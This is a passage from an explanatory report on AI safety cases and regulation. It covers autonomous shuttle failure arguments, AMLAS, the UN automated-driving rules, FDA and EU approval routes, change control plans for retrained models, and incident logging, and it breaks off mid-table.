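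0.05 × 0.01² + 0.95 × 0.00052² ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁶

This is five times the limit in the top claim. Both sets of tests are sound, but the argument wrongly multiplies two failure rates as if the failures were independent.

Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) mentions two types, undercutting and rebutting. The doubt about rain is an undercutting defeater because it undermines the inference from the evidence to the claim. A recording of the shuttle hitting a car that it should have avoided would be a rebutting defeater because it is direct evidence against the claim.

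The maker could answer the doubt by fitting a rain sensor and excluding heavy rain from the shuttle's operating conditions. Some heavy rain will still catch the shuttle before it can stop. If one in 20 of the heavy-rain cut-ins still happens, the probability becomes

0.0025 × 0.01² + 0.95 × 0.00052² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁷

The top claim now holds with some margin. But the case now also depends on a new claim, that the sensor recognises heavy rain soon enough, which needs its own evidence. The reviewer should also look for other shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or mud on the front of the shuttle.

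The doubt and its answer should both stay in the safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides a pattern for recording them, and notes that engineers often deal with doubts only implicitly. If someone later proposes removing the rain sensor to save money, the record will show why it is there.

### AMLAS and the learned component

The small case above treats the learned software as a box with a failure rate. AMLAS, the University of York's method, extends the argument into the box. The team works through six stages alongside development:

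| Stage | What the team has to argue | Example for the shuttle's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which system safety requirements the learned component must meet, and in what setting | It must report cars in the next lane out to 61 m when passengers may be standing |
| 2. Safety requirements | That the model's own requirements capture the system's | No more than one miss in 1,000 in each condition, and a small enough error in the car's sideways position |
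| 3. Data | That the data suit those requirements | Enough encounters for every combination of weather, light and road user |
| 4. Model learning | That the choice of model and training method is sound | Reasons for choosing this network, and checks that it has not memorised the route |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data the developers have not seen | Tests on other days and other streets |
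| 6. Deployment | That it still meets them inside the finished system | Tests on the shuttle's own computer, with a dirty lens and with the guard active |

The team ends each stage by completing an argument pattern, an outline of claims with blanks for the particular system. The top claim in the first pattern is that the learned component meets the safety requirements that the hazard analysis assigned to it. The later patterns support that claim, so a reviewer can start from the hazard of the shuttle being too close and follow the links down to a particular set of images. If testing in stage 5 reveals that the detector misses white vans at dusk, the team can follow the links back up to the requirement at risk, then revisit the data or the requirement itself.

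AMLAS takes the system safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis missed pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing, as Uber's did, the team could complete all six stages without noticing. The method is also laborious, requiring 34 items of evidence and documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through all of them for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The brake exists only in a simulator, so the example is useful mainly for showing other teams how a complete argument fits together.

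The University of York and the NHS have written a healthcare supplement that relates AMLAS to DCB0129, England's clinical safety standard for software makers. DCB0129 already requires a maker to keep a hazard log, appoint a clinician as safety officer and write a clinical safety case. The supplement adds the reasoning about data and models that the standard lacks. For the sepsis alert, scoping would cover the ward and its staff as well as the software, because an alert that arrives during a shift change may go unread. In stage 2, clinicians would turn "warn early enough to treat" into a minimum sensitivity and number of hours' notice.

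### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two closely related texts that make the safety case central to regulating automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries such as the United States, Canada and China. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts cover systems that can do all the driving under defined conditions, including systems that need a person ready to take over.

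The manufacturer has four main duties:

- It must run a safety management system, which auditors check.
- It must write a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence, for the driving system.
- It must show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
- It must monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems.

Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) point out in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the texts also assume a vehicle will not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road. If it did, the safety case would no longer describe the software in the vehicle.

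A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find and control hazards over a product's life. It specifies who may stop a launch, how staff report dangers, how the company checks its suppliers and who follows up on incidents. Uber had no such system at the time of the Tempe crash. To check whether a system works, an auditor could pick ten near misses from the past year and ask who recorded each, who decided what to do and what changed. If nobody made a decision about three of them, the system is not working, even if its manual is good.

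The UN texts sensibly require both a safety case and working company processes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, objects that regulating a company's processes sets no minimum level of safety for the vehicle. The objection is fair, since a well-organised company can still build a poor pedestrian detector. But a safety case describes the vehicle at one moment, and without working processes nobody would notice when it stopped being true.

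The two UN texts depend more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained, according to the forum's session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the EU's existing rules, by contrast, a tester can fail a vehicle on the cut-in formula. The UN texts require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", as Sidley notes, but the maker must propose and defend its own threshold for a cut-in.

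This choice is reasonable because a test track can reproduce only a tiny share of what happens on a road, and a maker can tune its software to pass a known test. But two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different decisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that makers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough. An authority can still run its own tests to confirm the maker's results. It would make sense to include some with fixed thresholds, such as the EU's cut-in rule, as a minimum that makers must meet regardless of their safety case.

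### When the rules take effect

After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the text of Regulation No. 185 to the participating countries on 30 July. The regulation enters into force unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the likely date is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a figure of roughly one month, which does not match the formal notice. Countries may accept the regulation but delay applying it.

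In the EU, the last step is publication in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). EU law then treats a UN regulation either as a requirement for approval or as an alternative to the EU's own rules. Guidance on interpreting the new texts is not due for adoption until March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the first applicants may have to work from a draft.

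Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no comparable date. The forum established it in June, but it is not binding in a country until that country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start that process and to notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot adopt the text.

### Type approval and self-certification

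The two texts differ mainly in who decides that a vehicle may go on sale:

| | Type approval, as in the EU and Japan | Self-certification, as in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides before sale | A national authority | The manufacturer |
| Who must review the safety case | The authority, with technical experts it appoints | Nobody, under current federal law |
| How the regulator stops an unsafe design | It refuses or withdraws approval | It investigates after sale and can order a recall |
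| Effect in other countries | Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval | None |

American law makes it hard to adopt the UN approach. Federal safety standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to determine whether its own vehicle complies. A manufacturer can measure a stopping distance, but it cannot check as objectively whether software drives as safely as a competent and careful person. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the global text but wants the United States to require safety cases only as documents that NHTSA could audit, with no review before sale.

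Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warns that safety cases could then become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants NHTSA to evaluate them or require independent experts to evaluate them. Outside evaluation seems the better approach for a first driverless design. A safety case that nobody outside the company has challenged is weak evidence, and a recall comes only after people have been exposed to the risk. The industry's worry about delay is still reasonable, because the UN text sets no time limit for a review and no appeals procedure.

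NHTSA has so far taken a voluntary approach. On 31 July 2026, it asked for comments on updated guidance for automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems. The comment period runs for a year. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, although American companies that want to sell abroad may follow it.

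### Review by a notified body

Medical device law seldom uses the term "safety case", but regulators ask for much of the same content. FDA guidance does recommend that makers of infusion pumps present their evidence as a safety case, so the maker of an AI-controlled pump would write one for American regulators as well.

In the EU, the manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays for the review. The notified body examines the technical file, which includes the risk analysis, the software tests and an evaluation of the clinical evidence. It also audits the manufacturer's quality management system. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and it audits the manufacturer again at least once a year.

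Notified bodies must also make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The visits became a legal duty after the scandal over the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body was approving its quality system. The implants did not match PIP's documents, which were in order. An AI maker could similarly mislead a reviewer by submitting results from one version of a model and selling another, so the reviewer should check that the version tested is the version sold.

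Outsiders can learn fairly little from this process. EU law requires a public summary of the safety and clinical evidence for implants and class III devices, but not for non-implantable class IIb devices. If the sepsis alert is in class IIb, a hospital would have to ask the manufacturer for the evidence.

### The FDA's three main routes

In the United States, the FDA reviews the device itself. The route depends on the risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market:

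| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use, and any technical differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness |
| De Novo | The device is of a new type, with low or moderate risk | General rules and special conditions for this type of device give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
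| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | The maker's own scientific evidence, usually including a clinical trial, gives that assurance |

The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by early December 2025. More than nine in ten went through clearance, and very few needed premarket approval.

Once the FDA grants a product De Novo status, makers of later products can seek clearance by comparison with that product. In 2018, the FDA granted De Novo status to IDx-DR, which detects eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. EyeArt, a competing product, later won clearance by comparison with IDx-DR.

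The same question arises for the sepsis alert. In April 2024, the FDA granted De Novo status to Sepsis ImmunoScore, AI software that estimates the risk of sepsis in patients with a suspected infection. An alert that monitors every adult on a ward has a broader purpose, so its maker would have to convince the FDA that the intended use is still the same or apply for its own De Novo status.

Clearance works well when the older device is a good standard of comparison, but small differences can add up over several generations. Suppose the original device has a sensitivity of 90%, and reviewers accept each successor if it is at most 2 percentage points worse than the one before. The fifth successor could have a sensitivity of 80% even though it and every earlier successor passed review. A fixed minimum sensitivity for the whole type of device prevents this, and the special conditions in a De Novo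 decision are a natural place to set one.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to find this kind of danger.

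Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports properly.

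AI developers can be just as tempted to believe that their product is "safe anyway." A company whose cars have driven a million miles without a serious crash may see the safety case as a formality, but that distance provides almost no evidence about how often the cars would cause deaths. The Nimrod had a much longer record, which still did not reveal the danger, partly because engineers had changed the aircraft over the years.

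Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, readable and written by people who know the system. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion that the system is safe. This advice is hard to reconcile with rules that demand ever more documentation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation similarly complains that the UN text extends the documentation far beyond the safety argument. A manufacturer can deal with this by writing a main argument of perhaps 20 pages and putting the details in linked files.

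### Looking for reasons to say no

Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already believes, is a risk because the people writing a safety case want the product approved. Nancy Leveson, co-author of the STPA handbook, has long argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby keep the safety case but make the search for flaws part of it. They note that outside reviewers are a good defence against the bias but usually arrive when most of the case is complete. They propose that the team look for defeaters systematically from the start and record each one with its answer. They also recommend a counter-case, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. For the shuttle, a few engineers would spend some weeks building the best argument that it will hit a car that cuts in, and they would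 probably consider the effect of the rain.

They also want teams to ask whether evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. Suppose that the shuttle would pass a dry track test 99% of the time if its guard were good enough, and 90% of the time if it were not. Someone who began with even odds should be only 52% sure of the guard after a pass:

0.99/(0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52

If a good guard passes a test in heavy spray 95% of the time and a poor one passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the guard is good to 83%. The spray test provides far stronger evidence, although a good guard is slightly more likely to fail it.

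It is harder to know when the search for doubts is complete, but a method biologists use to count fish can help. Suppose two reviewers work separately, one finding 12 doubts and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's doubts, so the second reviewer's 10 doubts are probably about half of the total, which puts the total at about 20 (12 × 10/6). Together they found 16, so about four remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious problems.

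Some researchers want to go further and calculate how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. But if the top claim depends on ten independent claims, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten are true is only about 60%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, reports considerable doubt among practitioners that such figures are reliable. It cites a survey of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named the method as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still uses the method because it may help compare one case with another. A regulator would be unwise to approve a vehicle because its maker calculated 95% confidence, but could reasonably ask which claim is weakest and what would strengthen it.

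### Who is able to check the argument

A maker that chooses its own argument can choose one that suits its product. Under the draft UNECE guidance, no approach to the careful-driver standard is presumed better than another. This flexibility makes sense while the research is unsettled, but it requires a reviewer with enough expertise to recognise a weak approach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation states that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN text calls for. The Alliance opposes review before sale, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but regulators have also found gaps. In September, the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, as well as instructions that match no requirement.

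Newer designs will be harder to review. Japan has asked the UN group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to deciding how to drive. The shuttle's safety case depends on separate claims about a detector and a guard. A single model has no separate detector to make claims about, and investigators may be unable to work out why the model failed. A maker could still argue from road tests and an independent guard, but the case would depend much more on them.

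Under mutual recognition, one authority's mistake can put a vehicle on the roads of many countries. In reply to a question from Switzerland, the UK said that the regulation's provisions on authorities' competence apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to countries that accept it. A manufacturer might therefore look for the least demanding authority. Sharing specialist reviewers between countries would reduce this risk. The UK has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that one thorough assessment could serve several car makers. It warns, however, that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

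Outside reviewers are not enough by themselves, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows. The UN text requires an independent review of the safety case, but according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, it does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need. A stricter rule would have the reviewer publish a list of the doubts they raised and the answers they accepted, and an empty list would be a warning sign.

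American companies have a particular reason to keep such a list short. In a lawsuit after a crash, the victim's lawyers can demand internal documents, and a recorded doubt about heavy rain could look like an admission that the company knew of the danger. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks for legal protection for internal safety analyses. Blanket protection would make it harder for victims to prove negligence. Federal law already has a narrower rule for the NTSB's accident reports, which bars their use as evidence in damages suits but leaves the underlying facts available to both sides. A similar rule could protect the recorded doubt and still let a court see the test results, the design and whether the company fitted the rain sensor.

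## Controlling changes after approval

An approval applies to the version of a system that the reviewers examined. Makers of machine-learning systems want to update them often, because new data can fix errors and conditions in hospitals and on roads change. Regulators would delay safety improvements if they reviewed every update from scratch, but without any review they would soon be responsible for products they had never examined.

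### Why a retrained model may be a different product

A hypothetical tool checks adults' chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest, and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. Version 1.0, which the FDA cleared, finds 920 of the 1,000 cases in a test set. A new version, retrained on more X-rays, finds 918.

The new version finds 30 cases that version 1.0 missed and misses 32 that version 1.0 found, so the two find almost the same number of cases but make different mistakes. After an edit to conventional software, engineers can usually trace which functions it affects and retest those. Retraining can change every number in the model, so engineers cannot assume that any of its behaviour is unchanged.

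American device law requires a new submission for any change to a cleared device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets this test and records its reasons. The FDA advises makers to compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version, so that a series of small edits counts together. Retraining meant to improve detection will often meet the test, and a new review takes months, so some makers will leave an outdated model in use.

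### The parts of a predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get changes approved in advance. The maker submits the plan with its application and, if the FDA authorises it, can make the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA accepted the first plans as early as 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice.

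A plan has three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. Each must be specific enough to test, and must keep the device within its intended use.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria and what happens if a version fails them.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes could affect one another.

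The description "We will retrain the model periodically to improve performance" would fail because it doesn't specify the data, the limits or the kind of improvement. A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan must generally file a new submission.

### A plan for the X-ray tool

A short plan for the pneumothorax tool could look like this. All the figures are invented, and radiologists would have to help set the real ones.

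| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Up to two releases a year, each retraining the same type of network on X-rays from more hospitals or new X-ray machines |
| Changes that need a new submission | Use in children, other findings such as fractures, a different type of network, or use without a radiologist |
| Training data | X-rays from at least five hospitals, each labelled by two radiologists, with no patient who is also in the test set |
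| Test set | 1,000 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 3,000 without, from hospitals that supply no training data; an outside laboratory holds them and replaces a third each year |
| Number of attempts | At most two candidate versions per release |
| Lost sensitivity overall | The 95% confidence interval must rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points against version 1.0 |
| Lost sensitivity by subgroup | The interval must rule out a loss of more than 5 points for women, patients over 75, bedside X-rays and patients without a chest drain, with at least 300 cases in each group |
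| Lost specificity | The interval must rule out a loss of more than 2 points, because false alarms push other urgent patients down the queue |
| Release | Five hospitals for the first month, then the rest; every user receives the version number and test results |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version within 24 hours if the update misses 15 or more of its first 100 confirmed cases |
| Impact assessment | Bedside X-rays often show chest drains, which the model could learn to use as a shortcut; the separate limit for patients without a drain controls this risk |

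The laboratory runs both versions on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. Only the cases on which the versions disagree contribute to the uncertainty, so the margin of error for the retrained model is roughly

1.96 × √(32 + 30)/1,000 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The observed loss is 0.2 points, so the true loss could plausibly be as high as 1.7, and the new version passes. If the laboratory had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 cases, the margin of error would have been about 2.4 points and the new version would have failed.

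In a subgroup of 300 cases with the same rate of disagreement, the margin is about 2.8 points. A 2-point limit there would reject most updates that were just as good as version 1.0, so the plan allows 5. A 5-point loss is large for the patients concerned, but the maker can tighten the limit only by collecting more cases from each group.

The rollback rule works because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, which shows what the tool missed. An update that still catches 92% of cases has about a 1% chance of being rolled back by bad luck, while one that catches only 80% has a 92% chance of being rolled back. At 88%, the chance is only 22%, so the rule detects large drops in sensitivity, but detecting smaller ones takes longer monitoring.

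### How change control fails

The plan compares every update with version 1.0 to keep small losses in sensitivity from adding up. If it compared each version with the one before, sensitivity could slip a little with every update, as it can over several generations of cleared devices. The maker must keep version 1.0 working so that the laboratory can also run it on the replacement images. Congress included a similar safeguard in the law on PCCPs, which requires a company seeking clearance by comparison with a device with a PCCP to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under its plan.

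**The test set wears out.** A version that is truly 2 points worse than version 1.0 has about a 2.5% chance of passing the overall limit. If the team could submit 20 such versions, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The developers can also make a test set less reliable without meaning to. If they look at the cases the model missed and collect similar ones for training, its score will rise faster than its performance on new patients. The plan therefore limits the number of test attempts, keeps the test images from the developers and replaces some of the images every year.

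**An update fixes one hazard and opens another.** Suppose the maker adds thousands of bedside X-rays to reduce missed cases in intensive care. Many of these patients already have a chest drain, the tube that treats a pneumothorax, and the model learns to look for the tube:

| | Version 1.0 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a drain found | 570 of 600 (95%) | 594 of 600 (99%) |
| Cases without a drain found | 350 of 400 (87.5%) | 334 of 400 (83.5%) |
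| All cases found | 920 of 1,000 (92%) | 928 of 1,000 (92.8%) |

Overall sensitivity has gone up, but the tool now misses more of the untreated patients. The limit for patients without a drain would almost certainly stop this release, because a measured loss of 4 points leaves too little room for the margin of error.

Vehicle updates can also introduce faults. In October 2021, an update to the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software caused false collision warnings and sudden braking in some cars. Tesla withdrew it within about a day and later recalled 11,704 vehicles. The company limited the harm by restoring the older software remotely, which is a good reason to test the rollback before each release.

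### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change is a substantial modification in either of these cases:

- The provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems.
- It alters the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

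Correcting a misspelt menu is therefore not substantial, even if the correction was unplanned. Unplanned retraining of the X-ray tool probably is substantial, because it affects accuracy. Extending the tool to children is substantial regardless of the test results, because it changes the intended purpose.

The word "planned" gives providers much the same option as a PCCP. For systems that keep learning after sale, the act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The X-ray tool's maker could put its American plan into the European file with few alterations, but would still need to check whether device law separately requires its notified body to approve the update. The act also doesn't specify how large a loss of accuracy "affects" compliance, so the plan's numerical limits are useful in Europe too.

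### Software updates for vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates for vehicles and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. An authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must then work out which vehicles it suits, whether it affects anything covered by a type approval, and whether it could make the vehicle less safe.

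If an update affects an approved system, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The approved software has a version identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the relevant UN regulation. For example, R157SWIN identifies the software covered by an approval for automated lane keeping. The manufacturer must change the identifier when a software change leads to an extension or a new approval. An inspector can read it from the car and compare it with the approval records.

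The regulation defines software as both digital data and instructions, so retraining a model counts as a software change even if the code stays the same. Vehicles must also protect updates against tampering. If a remote update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

| | US device law | EU AI Act | UN Regulation No. 156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a fresh review | A possible significant effect on safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | An effect on a system covered by type approval |
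| How the maker can prepare | A change control plan authorised by the FDA | Changes planned in the original conformity assessment | An audited process for handling updates |
| Who first judges a change | The maker | The provider | The manufacturer |

All of these systems depend on the company to recognise that a change is important. The vehicle rules best identify which software is in use, but an RXSWIN doesn't show how well the new version drives. A change control plan sets measurable limits on how much performance can drop, which the other two systems don't require. A driverless shuttle would benefit from both software identification and performance limits, tested on a fixed set of scenarios with vehicles cutting in and pedestrians crossing instead of the X-rays.

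### When another company changes the model

Generative models, which produce new text, images or other content, are harder to fit into such a plan. The X-ray tool gives one score per image, but a medical chatbot can receive almost any question. It can also give different answers to similar prompts, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA acknowledges that testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical.

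Many of these products also use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on, and its developer can update it at any time. Suppose the X-ray tool's maker adds a function that drafts radiology reports using another company's model. That company then updates the model, and the new version writes smoother reports but leaves out small findings more often. The device maker has changed nothing and may not know about the update.

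The best protection is a contract that requires the supplier to keep the tested version running unchanged, give several months' notice before retiring it, and provide access to its replacement for testing. The device maker can then treat the replacement like any other planned change.

A nightly test is a useful backup that limits the harm from a bad update. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, suggested this to the agency in 2024, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). If the maker ran 200 new cases every night and the normal rate of serious errors were 1%, or two a night, an alarm set at six errors would sound falsely about once every two months. If an update raised the error rate to 3%, the alarm would have a little over a 50% chance of sounding each night, so it would typically take about two nights to sound.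 Meanwhile, hospitals producing 1,000 reports a day would receive about 20 additional faulty drafts a day, which only keeping the version unchanged would prevent.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, has no legal force and takes no position on whether the agency would need new powers.

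The paper rates the risk of a function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, from giving information, through directing the user towards an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
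|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot may start with general information and end by recommending a dose. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because independence affects whether someone catches an error, not how often the model makes one, so a supervised function with frequent errors can be more dangerous than an independent one that is nearly always right.

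Covington points out that the paper doesn't explain how the grid relates to the existing device classes, or how much evidence each part would require. It also leaves open which generative functions count as medical devices.

The FDA is considering an approach to testing before sale that is modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. The maker would first use benchmarks to test the finished product's clinical knowledge and whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use, and answers consistently when a user rephrases a question. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, which could range from tests on old patient records, or running the product without using its output in care, to a prospective study. The FDA would assess the product as users receive it, because a foundation model's test scores do not show how the finished device behaves.

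The FDA's questions on changes are the most relevant to a PCCP. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options range from recording a change in the maker's own quality system to getting FDA authorisation before each change, with PCCPs as one possible mechanism. The agency also asks how makers should detect changes to another company's model. It suggests a voluntary, confidential master file, in which the model's developer could give the FDA details such as training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates, and which device makers could refer to with permission. Such a file would be useful, but the suppliers least willing to disclose information are the least likely to submit one.

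The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and perhaps using other AI systems as supervisors. Innolitics strongly supports this trade because a study before sale tests only one version and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Innolitics's clients would benefit from the change, but its point about versions is sound. Lenz doubts that much will change, since in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade even where its guidance allows it.

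The exchange seems reasonable for advice about a rash, where errors are usually mild and easy to correct. It is much harder to justify for stroke treatment, because monitoring finds an error only after a patient has received the wrong drug. Supervision by another AI system would also require evidence that the supervisor does not fail in the same cases as the device, especially if both use the same foundation model.

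### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they differ on several points. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and model developers among others, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It opposes using the grid as a "de facto new classification system" and fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could lead to very different duties.

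The Chamber also rejects testing general "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, partly because "competency" implies human-like ability. The two approaches may differ less in practice than their names suggest, since the FDA would choose the benchmarks according to the intended use.

The disagreement about products for patients is more substantial. The FDA is considering whether these products carry more risk because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber objects to any presumption that they do, and contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends changing a dose immediately. The distinction is fair, but it mainly concerns what happens after an error. A patient at home is still less likely than a nurse to notice a wrong dose recommendation, so it makes sense for the FDA to presume higher risk and let makers show why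 their product is different.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and asks for PCCPs and joint federal and state test schemes. Providers have an interest in avoiding liability, but they are right about changes to the model, because the device maker can negotiate with the foundation model supplier and a hospital that has no contract with that supplier cannot.

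### What comes next

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. Innolitics cites an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model for conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions, which may be why the spokesperson did not count it. This design is also sensible for change control, because a new language model cannot alter the protocol.

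On 1 October, the FDA published its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which runs to the end of September 2027. Its top priorities include its first draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on marketing submissions and lifecycle management for AI devices, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The lifecycle guidance has been a draft since January 2025, so makers of generative AI devices may have to write their first change control plans well before the FDA's advice is final.

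## Monitoring, reporting incidents and stopping use

A maker can control its own changes to a system, but not changes in the conditions around it, such as when a hospital buys new scanners or a road crew closes a lane with a pattern of cones that no test included. The maker learns of these changes through in-service monitoring, the collection and analysis of safety data from a system in use. Monitoring does little good unless someone who sees the data can also stop the system.

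### What the system has to record

The European Commission requires the driving system of a driverless vehicle to log 17 kinds of event, including messages to and from a remote operator, the start of an emergency manoeuvre, collisions, failures and minimal risk manoeuvres. Each entry must include a position, a reason where appropriate, a time accurate to one second and the software version. The data must survive a crash and a loss of power, and the maker must protect them against tampering.

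Timestamps recorded only to the nearest second are too coarse to reconstruct a crash. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the emergency, held back the brakes and sounded an alert within one second. A log that met only the EU minimum might give all these events the same time, although it would keep them in order. The minimum also doesn't require a record of how the software classified the pedestrian, which investigators needed to explain the crash. A careful manufacturer will therefore record much more than the law requires.

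The log also depends on the system detecting that something is wrong. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane can drive into it without an emergency manoeuvre or a failure that the log would record. The vehicle only has to keep a record of crossing a lane marking if an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds. The maker therefore has to find undetected errors in other ways, for example by comparing the car's route with the road authority's list of planned closures.

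The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically once its rules apply to them. According to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*, companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months, and records they reconstruct later do not count. Six months is too short for some medical uses. A cancer that a mammography tool missed may not be diagnosed for two years, and by then the hospital may have deleted the record of what the tool displayed.

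### Who must hear about an incident, and how soon

The main reporting duties have quite different triggers:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
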